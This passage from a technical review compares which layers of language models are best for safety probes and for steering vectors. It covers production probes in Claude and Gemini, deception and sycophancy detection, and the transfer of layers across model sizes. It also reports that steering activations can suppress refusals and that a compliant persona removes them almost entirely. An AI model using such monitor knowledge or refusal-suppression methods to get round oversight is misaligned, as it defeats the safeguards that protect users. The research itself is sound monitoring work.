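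The classifier's average accuracy on four test sets was 90.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 64.7% when the model itself judged the prompts, but this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers. Probes on early layers may also succeed partly because the harmful and harmless prompts use different words. The harmful training prompts described sexually explicit images and the harmless ones described scenes at home, and in Qwen3-4B the probes already separated the two well at layer 1. Liu and colleagues matched the structure of the prompts to reduce this problem, but matching structure can't remove every difference in wording.

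### Does the path across layers help?

A monitor could also follow how a score changes with depth. Two requests might end with the same score even though one looked harmful throughout and the other only near the end. Sim and Park designed Geometry-Lite to test whether such differences are informative. At each layer, it calculates a margin that is positive on the harmless side of a boundary and negative on the harmful side. It calculates this margin in three ways, from distances to the class means, from the nearest neighbours and from a trained linear probe. It then summarises each sequence of margins across the layers with 13 numbers.

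Seven of these describe the level of the margins, such as the final margin, the lowest margin and the share of layers on the harmful side. Two describe movement towards the harmful side, using the change between neighbouring layers:

Δm_l = m_(l+1) − m_l

The last four describe the shape of the path, including where it first crosses the boundary.

The useful signal is mainly how far a request's margins are on the harmful side and for how many layers they stay there. On familiar benchmarks, the level alone gave an AUROC of 0.954, almost the same as the 0.955 for all the numbers together, while movement alone gave 0.900 and shape alone 0.851. On the three hardest unseen benchmarks, adding movement to level raised the share of harmful requests caught at a 5% false alarm rate only from 29.8% to 30.4%.

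In Sim and Park's first table, the last method is a network trained only on the changes between layers. It did well on unseen benchmarks, but this doesn't show that movement is useful by itself. The network's input is the change in the whole activation vector, h_l − h_(l−1), and adding up these changes recovers how far the vector has moved from its starting point. The network can therefore learn about position as well as movement.

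### Residual stream or feed-forward output

Most of these probes read the residual stream after a complete layer. A probe can instead read only what the feed-forward step is about to add to the stream. In vision models, Odonnat and colleagues often got the best results from inside a feed-forward step. The evidence that this works best for safety concepts in language models is much weaker.

Cappelli argues in a LessWrong post that safety probes should read the feed-forward output at 40 to 70% depth. Cappelli reports that harmful and harmless prompts are two to six times better separated there than in the residual stream. In Phi-3 Mini, the separation at layer 16 of 32 (50% depth) was 0.392 in the feed-forward output and 0.063 in the residual stream. These results come from one author's test, and LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy AI assistance. The script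 in the post can't reproduce the comparison because it reads only the residual stream, and by default it uses only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.

The measure is also a poor guide to how well a probe would work. Cappelli defines separation as one minus the cosine between the average harmful vector and the average harmless vector. Suppose both averages share a component of length 10 and differ by +1 and −1 in another direction. Their cosine is 99/101, so the separation is only 0.02. Removing the shared component leaves the averages pointing in opposite directions, with a separation of 2. Yet the distance between the averages is 2 in both cases, and a linear probe would separate the classes equally well. The residual stream often has a large shared component, which could explain much of the reported difference.

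Reading only the feed-forward output also has a disadvantage. It contains what one layer adds, so a probe may miss something that an earlier layer wrote and this layer did not repeat. A probe that reads the residual stream at several layers avoids this problem. By giving layer l the weights w and layer l−1 the weights −w, it can calculate

w·h_l − w·h_(l−1) = w·block_l(h_(l−1))

This is a score for the layer's own contribution (attention and feed-forward steps together). Part of the benefit of combining layers could come from this, but finding out would require comparing all these options on the same safety data.

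### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published papers on probes for their production models, and they chose different layers.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a single linear probe that detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each token, the probe reads the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose earlier attacks had not been used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Every version that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

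A probe can read every layer with little extra compute once the model has run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for a model with 46 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe runs while Claude is writing, so it has to score replies before they are complete. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight in training to the places where this average is highest. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without a large penalty. Each change reduced successful attacks, and the two together reduced them most.

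In the production version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score combines the two, which works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. During a month of testing on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier one that ran a separate classifier on every exchange.

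In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only one layer, "a layer from the middle of the model". The researchers don't give its number or explain why they chose it, and they list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

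Their main problem was long text. They trained most probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. When an attack was somewhere in a long prompt, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of cases, and an attention probe missed 88%. Their selected probe missed 3%. It calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. All these probes read the same layer, so a monitor can improve this much without changing its depth.

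Storage may be one reason to use a single layer, although Kramár and colleagues do not give it. Even one layer's activations for their long prompts did not fit in the memory of their accelerator chips, and storing every layer's activations would take many times more space. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by recomputing activations during training. Their result is more direct evidence about how many layers to read because they compared different numbers of layers, but they tested only one kind of misuse in one model. Neither paper shows whether using all layers would also have worked better for Gemini.

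### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest choosing a layer in three steps. The first is to sweep about ten depths, using the same kind of probe and the same tokens as the final monitor, because both can change which layer looks best. If nearly every layer reaches an AUROC close to 1, as in Wilam's experiments, the sweep needs harder examples or a stricter measure, such as the share of cases caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

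The second step is to keep every layer that scores about as well as the best one. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, a tolerance of 0.01 AUROC for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B would keep the tested layers from 12 to 18 (38 to 56% depth). The tolerance should be generous, because the layer that transfers best may not be the one that scores best on the training data, as with corrupted images in vision models. This procedure need not favor the shallowest of these layers, as Joeres and colleagues' tool for protein models does. A monitor on a working chatbot saves little computation by reading an early layer, since the model has to run to the end anyway.

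The third step is to choose among the remaining layers using data unlike the training set. With several datasets, one can train on all but one, test each layer on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Sim and Park chose the layer for their single-layer probe using data from the benchmarks it had trained on, so its AUROC of 0.842 on unseen benchmarks may understate what a single layer can do. The same test can evaluate combinations of layers, which are worth the extra complexity only if they outperform the best single layer.

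Kramár and colleagues show how to set up such a test, although they used it to choose thresholds and training runs instead of layers. Their ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and their validation prompts from another. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a monitor that often interrupts harmless users would be impractical. They ran the final test on different data, including long prompts and jailbreaks that appeared in neither earlier set. A separate final test is necessary because the best score among many layers is partly due to luck.

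The validation data also have to resemble the inputs the monitor will later receive. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the test data.

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe would be a good case for trying this procedure. Researchers could use a new set of lies to compare the ten layers on the probe's plateau, and keep Roleplaying for the final test. This would show whether a better choice of layer could fix the probe's poor transfer or whether the training examples have to change.

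## Which layers should steering vectors change?

A probe for a safety-relevant concept often works about equally well over half the network, but recent experiments show that a steering vector may do nothing even at a layer where probes are most accurate. Adding the vector at the layer with the best probe, or simply in the middle of the network, can fail completely.

### Steering earlier than the best detection layer

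Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers for steering Llama-3.1-8B with a separate test. They gave the model a transcript that did not show the behaviour, such as a candid reply, and asked whether the assistant in it had shown the behaviour. Let D be the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". They added the mean-difference direction to the transcript's tokens at one layer at a time and calculated

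effect = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_with and D_without are the averages for unaltered transcripts with and without the behaviour. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and 1 means that it changed the model's judgement as much as a transcript that really showed the behaviour would. Neighbouring layers had similar effects, so Bajwa and Poesio chose the five consecutive layers with the highest total:

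| Concept | Best detection layer | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (38%) | 11–15 (34–47%) |
| Sycophancy | 19 (59%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |
| High stakes | 20 (63%) | 6–10 (19–31%) |

For sycophancy and high stakes, the steering layers end nine and ten layers before the best detection layer. For deception the two coincide.

However, the test's design favours early layers. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript's tokens, while the answer came from a later token. That token can pick up the change only through attention in layers after the steered one, so a change in a late layer has little chance to reach it. The test shows which layers to steer to affect the model's judgement of a text it has read, and these may not be the best layers for changing what it writes.

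Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model while it wrote replies, and had another language model score the behaviour from 1 to 10. On prompts like those in the training data, the high-stakes score rose from 4.1 to 7.5 at the highest strength. On real chatbot conversations it rose only from 1.7 to 2.4, although the effect on the model's judgement was 1.34. Deception scores also barely changed. When generating replies, they steered only the layers they had already chosen, so steering other layers might have changed the replies more.

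### Emotion in models that process text, sound and images

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) used generated text to find the best steering layer. They studied three models that accept text, sound and images, and tried to make their replies more joyful, angry or sad. A separate classifier scored the emotion in each reply. They also trained probes on sound or images and tested whether the probes could recognise an emotion in text.

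| Model | Layers | Best layer for probes | Best layer for steering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) | 7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) | 10 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) | 9 |

In these percentages, the first layer is 0% and the last is 100%. In MiniCPM the order is reversed, and the best steering layer comes after the best probe layer.

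In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy direction at the last layer raised the probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, and adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between the four-layer and last-layer effects, but the four-layer test added the direction at full strength four times. Layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of the last layer, though this ratio is uncertain because the confidence intervals for both effects include zero. A larger sweep supported the general pattern, with effects near zero in the first six and last three layers and a peak for joy at layer 18.

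Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer falls within a narrow band, 48 to 74% depth, whatever the model. Three models are a small sample for such a claim, and one of them, MiniCPM, hardly responded to steering. Changing four of its layers raised joy by only 0.02, so its best layer may be barely better than the others. Probe accuracy can still help in choosing a layer. Its correlation with the steering effect across layers was 0.36 to 0.55, probably in part because both are low in early layers.

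### Later layers have to act on the change

A probe's score depends only on what the model has computed up to the layer being probed, while a steering vector acts only through later layers. If an operator adds the vector too early, the model may not yet represent the property in that form, and later layers may not respond to it. Adding it too late leaves few layers to turn it into a different reply.

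After the last layer, only the output step remains, and it multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a steering vector added at the last layer therefore gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the text is about. This can make "great" more likely than "terrible", but it can't make a model more sycophantic in general, because whether a word is sycophantic depends on the question. "Germany" is a sycophantic answer to a professor who thinks Bishkek is in Germany, but a correct answer to one who asks which country Berlin is in. To increase sycophancy, the vector has to be added early enough for later layers to combine it with the question.

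Sadeghi and Becker have results that fit this account well. At ten depths, they added a mean-difference vector with a tenth of the length of the activation. For truthfulness, they measured how much the log-probability of the true answer rose relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words such as "great" against eight negative ones, as the next word after "Overall, the experience was". The table shows most of the depths for the two models with 32 layers:

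| Layer | Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (12.5%) | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 8 (25%) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 (31%) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 14 (44%) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 16 (50%) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 20 (62.5%) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 (75%) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
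| 28 (87.5%) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

At layer 28 of Llama, a probe can still detect truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.937, but steering there has only about 2% of the effect it has at layer 10. The layer 28 vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text about 15 times as much as the layer 4 vector, so its small effect on truthfulness isn't because it was too weak. Sentiment steering, by contrast, remains strong up to the last depth tested, as one would expect if adding a fixed amount to the scores of positive words is enough to change sentiment.

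Wang and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion first entered the lens's top 50 at layer 23 (the median over 90 runs). The steering effect peaked at about layer 19, and probe accuracy came within 5% of its maximum at layer 20. On their account, steering works best when the representation is stable but the model has not yet committed to particular words. They turn this into a formula:

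steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, p_l − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

Here p_l is the probe accuracy at layer l, L is the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds for the accuracy and the number of remaining layers. The formula places the steering peak at the right layer in Qwen2.5-Omni, one layer off in Phi-4 and nine layers off in MiniCPM. But Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately to each model, using two adjustable numbers to match one peak. The close matches in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 are therefore weak evidence for the formula, and the error in MiniCPM shows that it is incomplete.

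### A good probe can be a poor steering vector

Even at the right layer, the direction that best separates examples may not be the one that best changes the model. Suppose a property shifts activations by 1 along one axis and not at all along a second. Within each class, activations have a standard deviation of 1 along both axes and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The mean-difference direction, (1, 0), separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.76, while the best linear probe, (1, −0.9), reaches 0.95. The second axis contains no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it cancels most of the noise on the first.

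Used as a steering vector, (1, −0.9) would also push activations down the second axis, where the classes do not differ. That part of the push would have no effect or would change something unrelated.

Sadeghi and Becker steered with the same family of directions that they had used as probes, scaled to equal length:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)‖

Σ is again the covariance within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction like (1, −0.9), and a large λ gives one close to the mean difference. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, which in this study is the average variance per dimension within a class. To steer, they replaced each activation h with h + a‖h‖w_λ.

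Some directions disturb a model more than others at the same strength a, so they compared directions at an equal side effect,

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_steered) over 200 neutral sentences

where p₀ and p_steered are the probabilities of the next token without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

At 44% depth, the best probes had λ near τ, while the best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which put them much closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

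The size of the loss depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions did 27 to 56% better. Most of that advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-12B's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 but still changed the model's answers.

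Bajwa and Poesio's results agree for deception and high stakes, where the mean difference worked best for steering and a trained probe worked best for detection on unfamiliar data. For sycophancy, a direction from a trained attention probe worked best for steering. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that averaging over the reply diluted the mean difference.

### Steering towards a single word

The evidence so far favours early or middle layers for most concepts, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite for factual answers. Billa studied Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, using questions with one-word answers, including sums, capitals, opposites, analogies and sequences such as the days of the week.

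The method, called the Linear Accessibility Profile, is based on the logit lens. Its main measure is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first at a given layer:

A_lin(l) = (number of prompts whose top-ranked word at layer l is correct) / (number of prompts)

This accuracy was zero for all five kinds of question up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

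Billa then steered the model towards a particular answer. For sequences the target was "November". The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the others, and Billa added it to the other prompts. Efficiency is the rise in the target's probability divided by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts, so a high value means a large effect with little collateral change. The table compares the layer with the highest lens accuracy with the middle layer:

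| Task | Recommended layer | Rise in probability | Efficiency | Rise at layer 13 (50%) | Efficiency at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 (92%) | 0.157 | 1.310 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Word changes | 24 (92%) | 0.386 | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 (92%) | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 (88%) | 0.239 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| Geography | 25 (96%) | 0.003 | 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

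For sequences, the vector at layer 24 raised the probability of "November" by 0.157, with collateral effects of about 0.12 nats (0.157/1.310). At layer 13, it had no effect. Steering failed for geography because the lens is unreliable at layer 25, the final layer in Billa's numbering. An exhaustive search found that layer 22 was best.

The exact sizes are uncertain. Another comparison in the same paper gives a rise of 0.350 for sequences at layer 24, and the "November" vector came from only ten prompts. The contrast between late and middle layers is much clearer, and it also appeared in whole sentences when Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 (85%) made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 left its text unchanged.

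Billa explains the results with three regimes. To tell them apart, Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to convert the activation into a form the output step could use to produce the answer.

- If neither the lens nor the network finds the answer, the model does not yet represent it, and no steering method can work.
- If only the network finds it, the answer is present in a form the output step cannot use. Mean-difference steering fails, but another method, such as amplifying a feature from a sparse autoencoder, might work.
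- If the lens finds it, mean-difference steering works.

The middle of Gemma-2-2B belongs to the second regime for sequences, geography and arithmetic. For each, the network found more than half of the answers by layer 11, while the lens found none up to layer 15. For word changes and analogies, the network did not pass 50% until layers 19 and 20, so the middle layers are closer to the first regime.

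The boundary between the first two regimes is doubtful. On geography, the network reached 100% accuracy although the model answered only 60% of the questions correctly. The network must have learned some answers from its own training, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents them. The claim that no method can work in the first regime is also too strong, because an early intervention can alter what the model will use to work out the answer. For example, replacing the starting vectors for "Big Ben" with those for "Eiffel Tower" would change the answer, although the model represents no answer at that depth.

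Across 24 further concepts, each with two possible answers, a concept's highest lens accuracy predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but at least 0.84 in the other three models.

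Billa also reports that trained probes are a poor guide to which layers to steer, because they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, while steering in early layers had no effect. This comparison may be less informative than it looks, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the probes had to separate these from the rest, a probe that always output "no" would be 98% accurate.

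### Do facts and behaviours need different layers?

The results are easier to reconcile if the best layer depends on the output that steering has to change. Late layers worked well in Billa's experiments and in Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiments, which both measured the probability of particular next words. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the question, and steering for truthfulness worked best at 31 to 44% depth.

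Steering for joy did nothing at the end of Qwen2.5-Omni, while steering for positive sentiment, a similar concept, was strongest at the last depth tested in Qwen3.5-9B. Different measurements may explain this. Wang and colleagues scored replies of up to 80 tokens, and raising the probability of "great" relative to "terrible" matters little in a reply that would contain neither word. The models and vectors also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Measuring both the next word and the tone of whole replies at every layer of one model would test the explanation directly.

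Refusal seems to behave like a broad behaviour. Billa found that steering on refusal in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B worked from about the middle layer onwards. But for this test Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, because refusal is not a single word that the lens could rank. No one has shown that the lens-based profile finds the best layer for a broad behaviour such as sycophancy.

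An operator who wanted the model to say "Germany" would therefore start with late layers, while one who wanted to change how it treats mistaken professors in general would do better to search layers between about 20% and 75% depth.

### Choosing layers without trying them all

Testing each layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 experiments, but testing every set of five layers would take 201,376. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that can identify promising layers in advance.

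*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores each layer on consistency and on discriminability, meaning how well the layer separates examples with and without the behaviour, then steers the highest-scoring layers. It reuses the activations used to compute the steering vectors, so it needs no extra data and almost no extra computation. Sun and colleagues report that it controls behaviour better than existing ways of choosing layers.

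Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a simpler rule. They compute the mean-difference direction at every layer and keep the one that is most similar, on average, to those of the other layers. Call it d. They then steer only those layers where

(μ⁺·d)(μ⁻·d) < 0

which means that the two class averages lie on opposite sides of zero along d. A layer with averages of 3 and −2 qualifies, and one with averages of 6 and 1 does not, although the distance between the classes is 5 in both. In Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were close together in early layers, clearly opposite in the middle, and less far apart near the end.

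The rule makes more sense for Dang and Ngo's rotation method than for ordinary vector addition. They rotate the activation by a chosen angle within a plane that contains d, and the effect of a rotation depends on where activations lie relative to zero. Adding a vector doesn't depend on this, so the excluded layer in the example might steer just as well.

Both methods rely on how well a layer separates examples, which seems to conflict with the finding that the best layer to read is often not the best to change. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues argue in *Predictable Steering* that separation is a reliable guide if it is measured along the steering direction. They use d′, which compares the distance between two classes with the spread within them. A trained probe's accuracy, by contrast, may depend on a direction that no one would use for steering.

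The distinction can't fully explain the gaps, because Bajwa and Poesio also chose their detection layers with mean-difference directions and still found gaps of nine and ten layers. Separation scores can narrow the search, but the final choice should depend on steering at the few best candidate layers and measuring the result.

### One layer or several

In a residual stream, a vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum, since every later layer only adds to it. Its influence can still fade within a few layers:

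- The stream may grow. Later layers normalise their input, so if the activation doubles in length, the added vector has half its original share. Dang and Ngo found that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grow rapidly in the early layers and again near the output.
- Later layers may write a vector that partly cancels the addition.
- They may compute the property again from other tokens that the operator did not change.
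- They may represent the property along a different direction, so that the vector from layer 10 means little at layer 15.

Sanghavi observed such fading in the early layers of an image model. It is less clear how quickly steering vectors fade in language models, and steering a single layer is sometimes enough. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered one layer at a time and shifted how happy or sad a language model rated a story.

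Steering several layers renews the steering signal at each one, and each layer can receive a vector computed from its own activations. Bajwa and Poesio did this with their blocks of five layers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* varies the steering strength across the whole network along a bell curve that peaks at one depth. On MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge, this improved honesty more than single-layer steering did in six of seven models.

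Steering additional layers doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers. For joy, 8 of the pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their two single-layer effects, but for sadness, half of the pairs did worse than the best single layer.

Many of these comparisons also give the multi-layer method an advantage. Wang and colleagues added a vector of strength 0.12 at each of four layers, which steers the model much more strongly than adding one at a single layer, but they did not test a single layer at a higher strength. A fair test would match the two versions on their side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did for directions.

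### The cost in coherence and safety

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test, the mean-difference direction at strength 1 raised the sycophancy score from about 1 to 9.7 out of 10, but coherence fell to 2.9. A high sycophancy score means little when the replies barely make sense. The model also became less likely to judge a candid transcript sycophantic, so the two measures of success gave opposite results. At strength 2, coherence fell to 1, the lowest possible score.

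The side effects of steering depend on depth as well as strength. Billa measured how much a small random perturbation at each layer changes the model's output. For arithmetic, a perturbation at layer 18 changed the output 2.5 times as much as one of similar relative size at layer 24, after adjusting for the perturbation's length. An earlier intervention passes through more layers that can amplify its side effects, which is a reason not to steer earlier than necessary.

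More careful methods reduce the damage. Dang and Ngo's method rotates activations without changing their length. In eight models, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed below their limit at every angle. Earlier rotation methods often exceeded that limit, especially in small models. The improvement may come partly from preserving length and partly from leaving unsuitable layers unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering four layers towards joy raised perplexity from 5.6 to 8.4 but did not reduce accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

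Capability tests like these can miss a loss of safety. Dang and Ngo evaluated their method by suppressing refusals, and the steered models kept nearly all their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Changing a model's character can also suppress refusals, as Zhong and Li's compliant persona did almost completely in Llama. An operator who steers for another purpose, such as a friendlier tone, should therefore measure refusals separately.

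There is also little evidence here about suppressing bad behaviour, the task an overseer would care about most. Bajwa and Poesio only steered examples that were already honest, candid or low-stakes. Steering with negative strengths had no consistent effect on these examples, and it is unknown whether steering the same layers would make a sycophantic model candid.

One promising approach is to steer only when a probe flags the input. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models at 44% depth towards saying "I don't know". This replaced 18 to 44% of wrong answers with an admission of ignorance when the answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5% when the model gave the same wrong answer consistently. In Llama, steering also removed 7.5% of the correct answers. Steering only on questions that a probe had flagged reduced that loss to 2.5% and kept 65% of the benefit. In Qwen, the probe reduced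 the loss from 3.0% to 0.8% and kept 84% of the benefit. In Gemma, the loss was already below 1% without the probe. The probe and the steering vector used the same layer in this experiment, but they could use different ones.

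## Does the profile hold across model sizes and families?

Two models can have depth profiles of the same shape even though the best layer sits at a different relative depth in each. The peak in intrinsic dimension, for example, comes much later in OPT-6.7B than in Pythia-6.9B, although both have 32 layers. A probe that works at layer 12 of a 32-layer model therefore may not work at layer 30 of an 80-layer one, even though the relative depth is the same. Relative depth was a better guide within the Image GPT and ESM-2 series, where the main landmarks in the profile stayed at about the same percentage of depth as the models grew.

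There is evidence that the profile recurs for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. But probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models never rose above chance, while those on models with more than 7 billion parameters reached 70 to 80%, and those on versions trained to reason exceeded 90%. A small model may therefore have no best layer to reuse in a larger one. This depends on the concept, since Llorente-Saguer's probes detected harmful requests very well in models with about a billion parameters.

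### Similar layers in different models

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, took the last token's vector after every layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at each layer. For every pair of models, they then calculated what fraction of these neighbours each layer of one model shared with each layer of the other. By chance, two layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours.

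One of their examples is a text about ice climbing. Llama-3.1-8B's layer 10 and Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 had seven of the text's ten nearest neighbours in common. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten were different, and six of these also appeared at layer 40 of the Gemma model. A text's nearest neighbours can therefore be more similar at corresponding depths of two models than at different depths of one model.

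The two models can agree on something that isn't abstract. For example, many of the neighbours at the earlier pair of layers end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The depths of these layers also match only loosely, since layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 is 48% of the way through the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B.

In all 276 pairs of models, corresponding layers were more similar on average than other layers. A t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair. That test treats each comparison of two layers as independent, but neighbouring layers contain much the same information. Wolfram and Schein therefore repeated the test with a bootstrap that shuffles the comparisons in five-by-five blocks of layers, and the largest p-value was still 0.005.

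The test is a loose one, however. For models with n and m layers, where n is the larger number, it counts layer i of the longer model and layer j of the shorter one as corresponding if

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

When one model has 80 layers and the other has 32, layer 10 of the shorter model corresponds to every layer from 10 to 58 of the longer one. A significant result therefore shows that similar representations appear in a similar order, but not that they appear at the same relative depth. Better evidence for relative depth is that each layer's most similar layer in the other model was never far from the same relative position.

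How layers correspond between large and small models varies with depth. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers matched almost one to one. The many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar to each other. They found this pattern in most comparisons, with the one-to-one match covering roughly the first 15 to 20 layers. They suggest that every model needs about the same number of steps to parse its input, but a small model has to do the more abstract work in fewer steps.

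In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found a more even correspondence between the layers of a smaller and a larger model. They trained linear maps to predict the activations at each layer of Qwen2.5-14B from those at each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, from which the researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But the two models come from one family and have 48 and 28 layers, so this is a less demanding test than comparing models with 80 and 32 layers.

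Both results also depend on the text. Wolfram and Schein found the same pattern with film reviews, but only a weak version when one model processed English passages and the other processed their German translations. Neither result shows where a particular concept, such as deception, is easiest to read.

### Converting a layer from 70 to 8 billion parameters

Deception and high stakes allow a direct check, because researchers have chosen probe layers for both in an 80-layer Llama model and in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying the relative depth in the larger model by 32 gives the layer to expect in the smaller one:

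| Concept | Layer chosen in Llama-3.3-70B | Expected layer in Llama-3.1-8B | Layer chosen in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 22 of 80 (28%) | 9 | 12 (38%) |
| High stakes | 31 of 80 (39%) | 12 | 20 (63%) |

For deception, the expected layer is layer 9, just before layers 11 to 20, where Bajwa and Poesio found an almost perfect AUROC. A probe at layer 9 might still work well, but someone who relied on the conversion would have missed that range. For high stakes, the expected layer is eight layers too early.

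In both cases, the concept was read at a smaller relative depth in the larger model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a larger model may develop an internal understanding of the stakes earlier. They cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that linear representations of truth strengthen with scale, but a representation can become stronger without appearing earlier. Another possible explanation, based on the one-to-one match between early layers, is that a concept takes a certain number of layers to form, and those layers make up a smaller share of a model with more layers.

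For both concepts, the layer chosen in the larger model lies between the same layer number and the same relative depth as in the 8-billion-parameter model. For deception, that range runs from layer 12 to layer 30, and the chosen layer was 22. For high stakes, it runs from layer 20 to layer 50, and the chosen layer was 31. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but an engineer who moves a probe to a deeper model could start by searching in that range.

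Differences in method could also explain the shift. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers by the AUROC of a mean-difference probe, while McKenzie and colleagues used the accuracy of a trained probe. For high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio also left out the formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. For deception, they based their own training set on Apollo Research's design.

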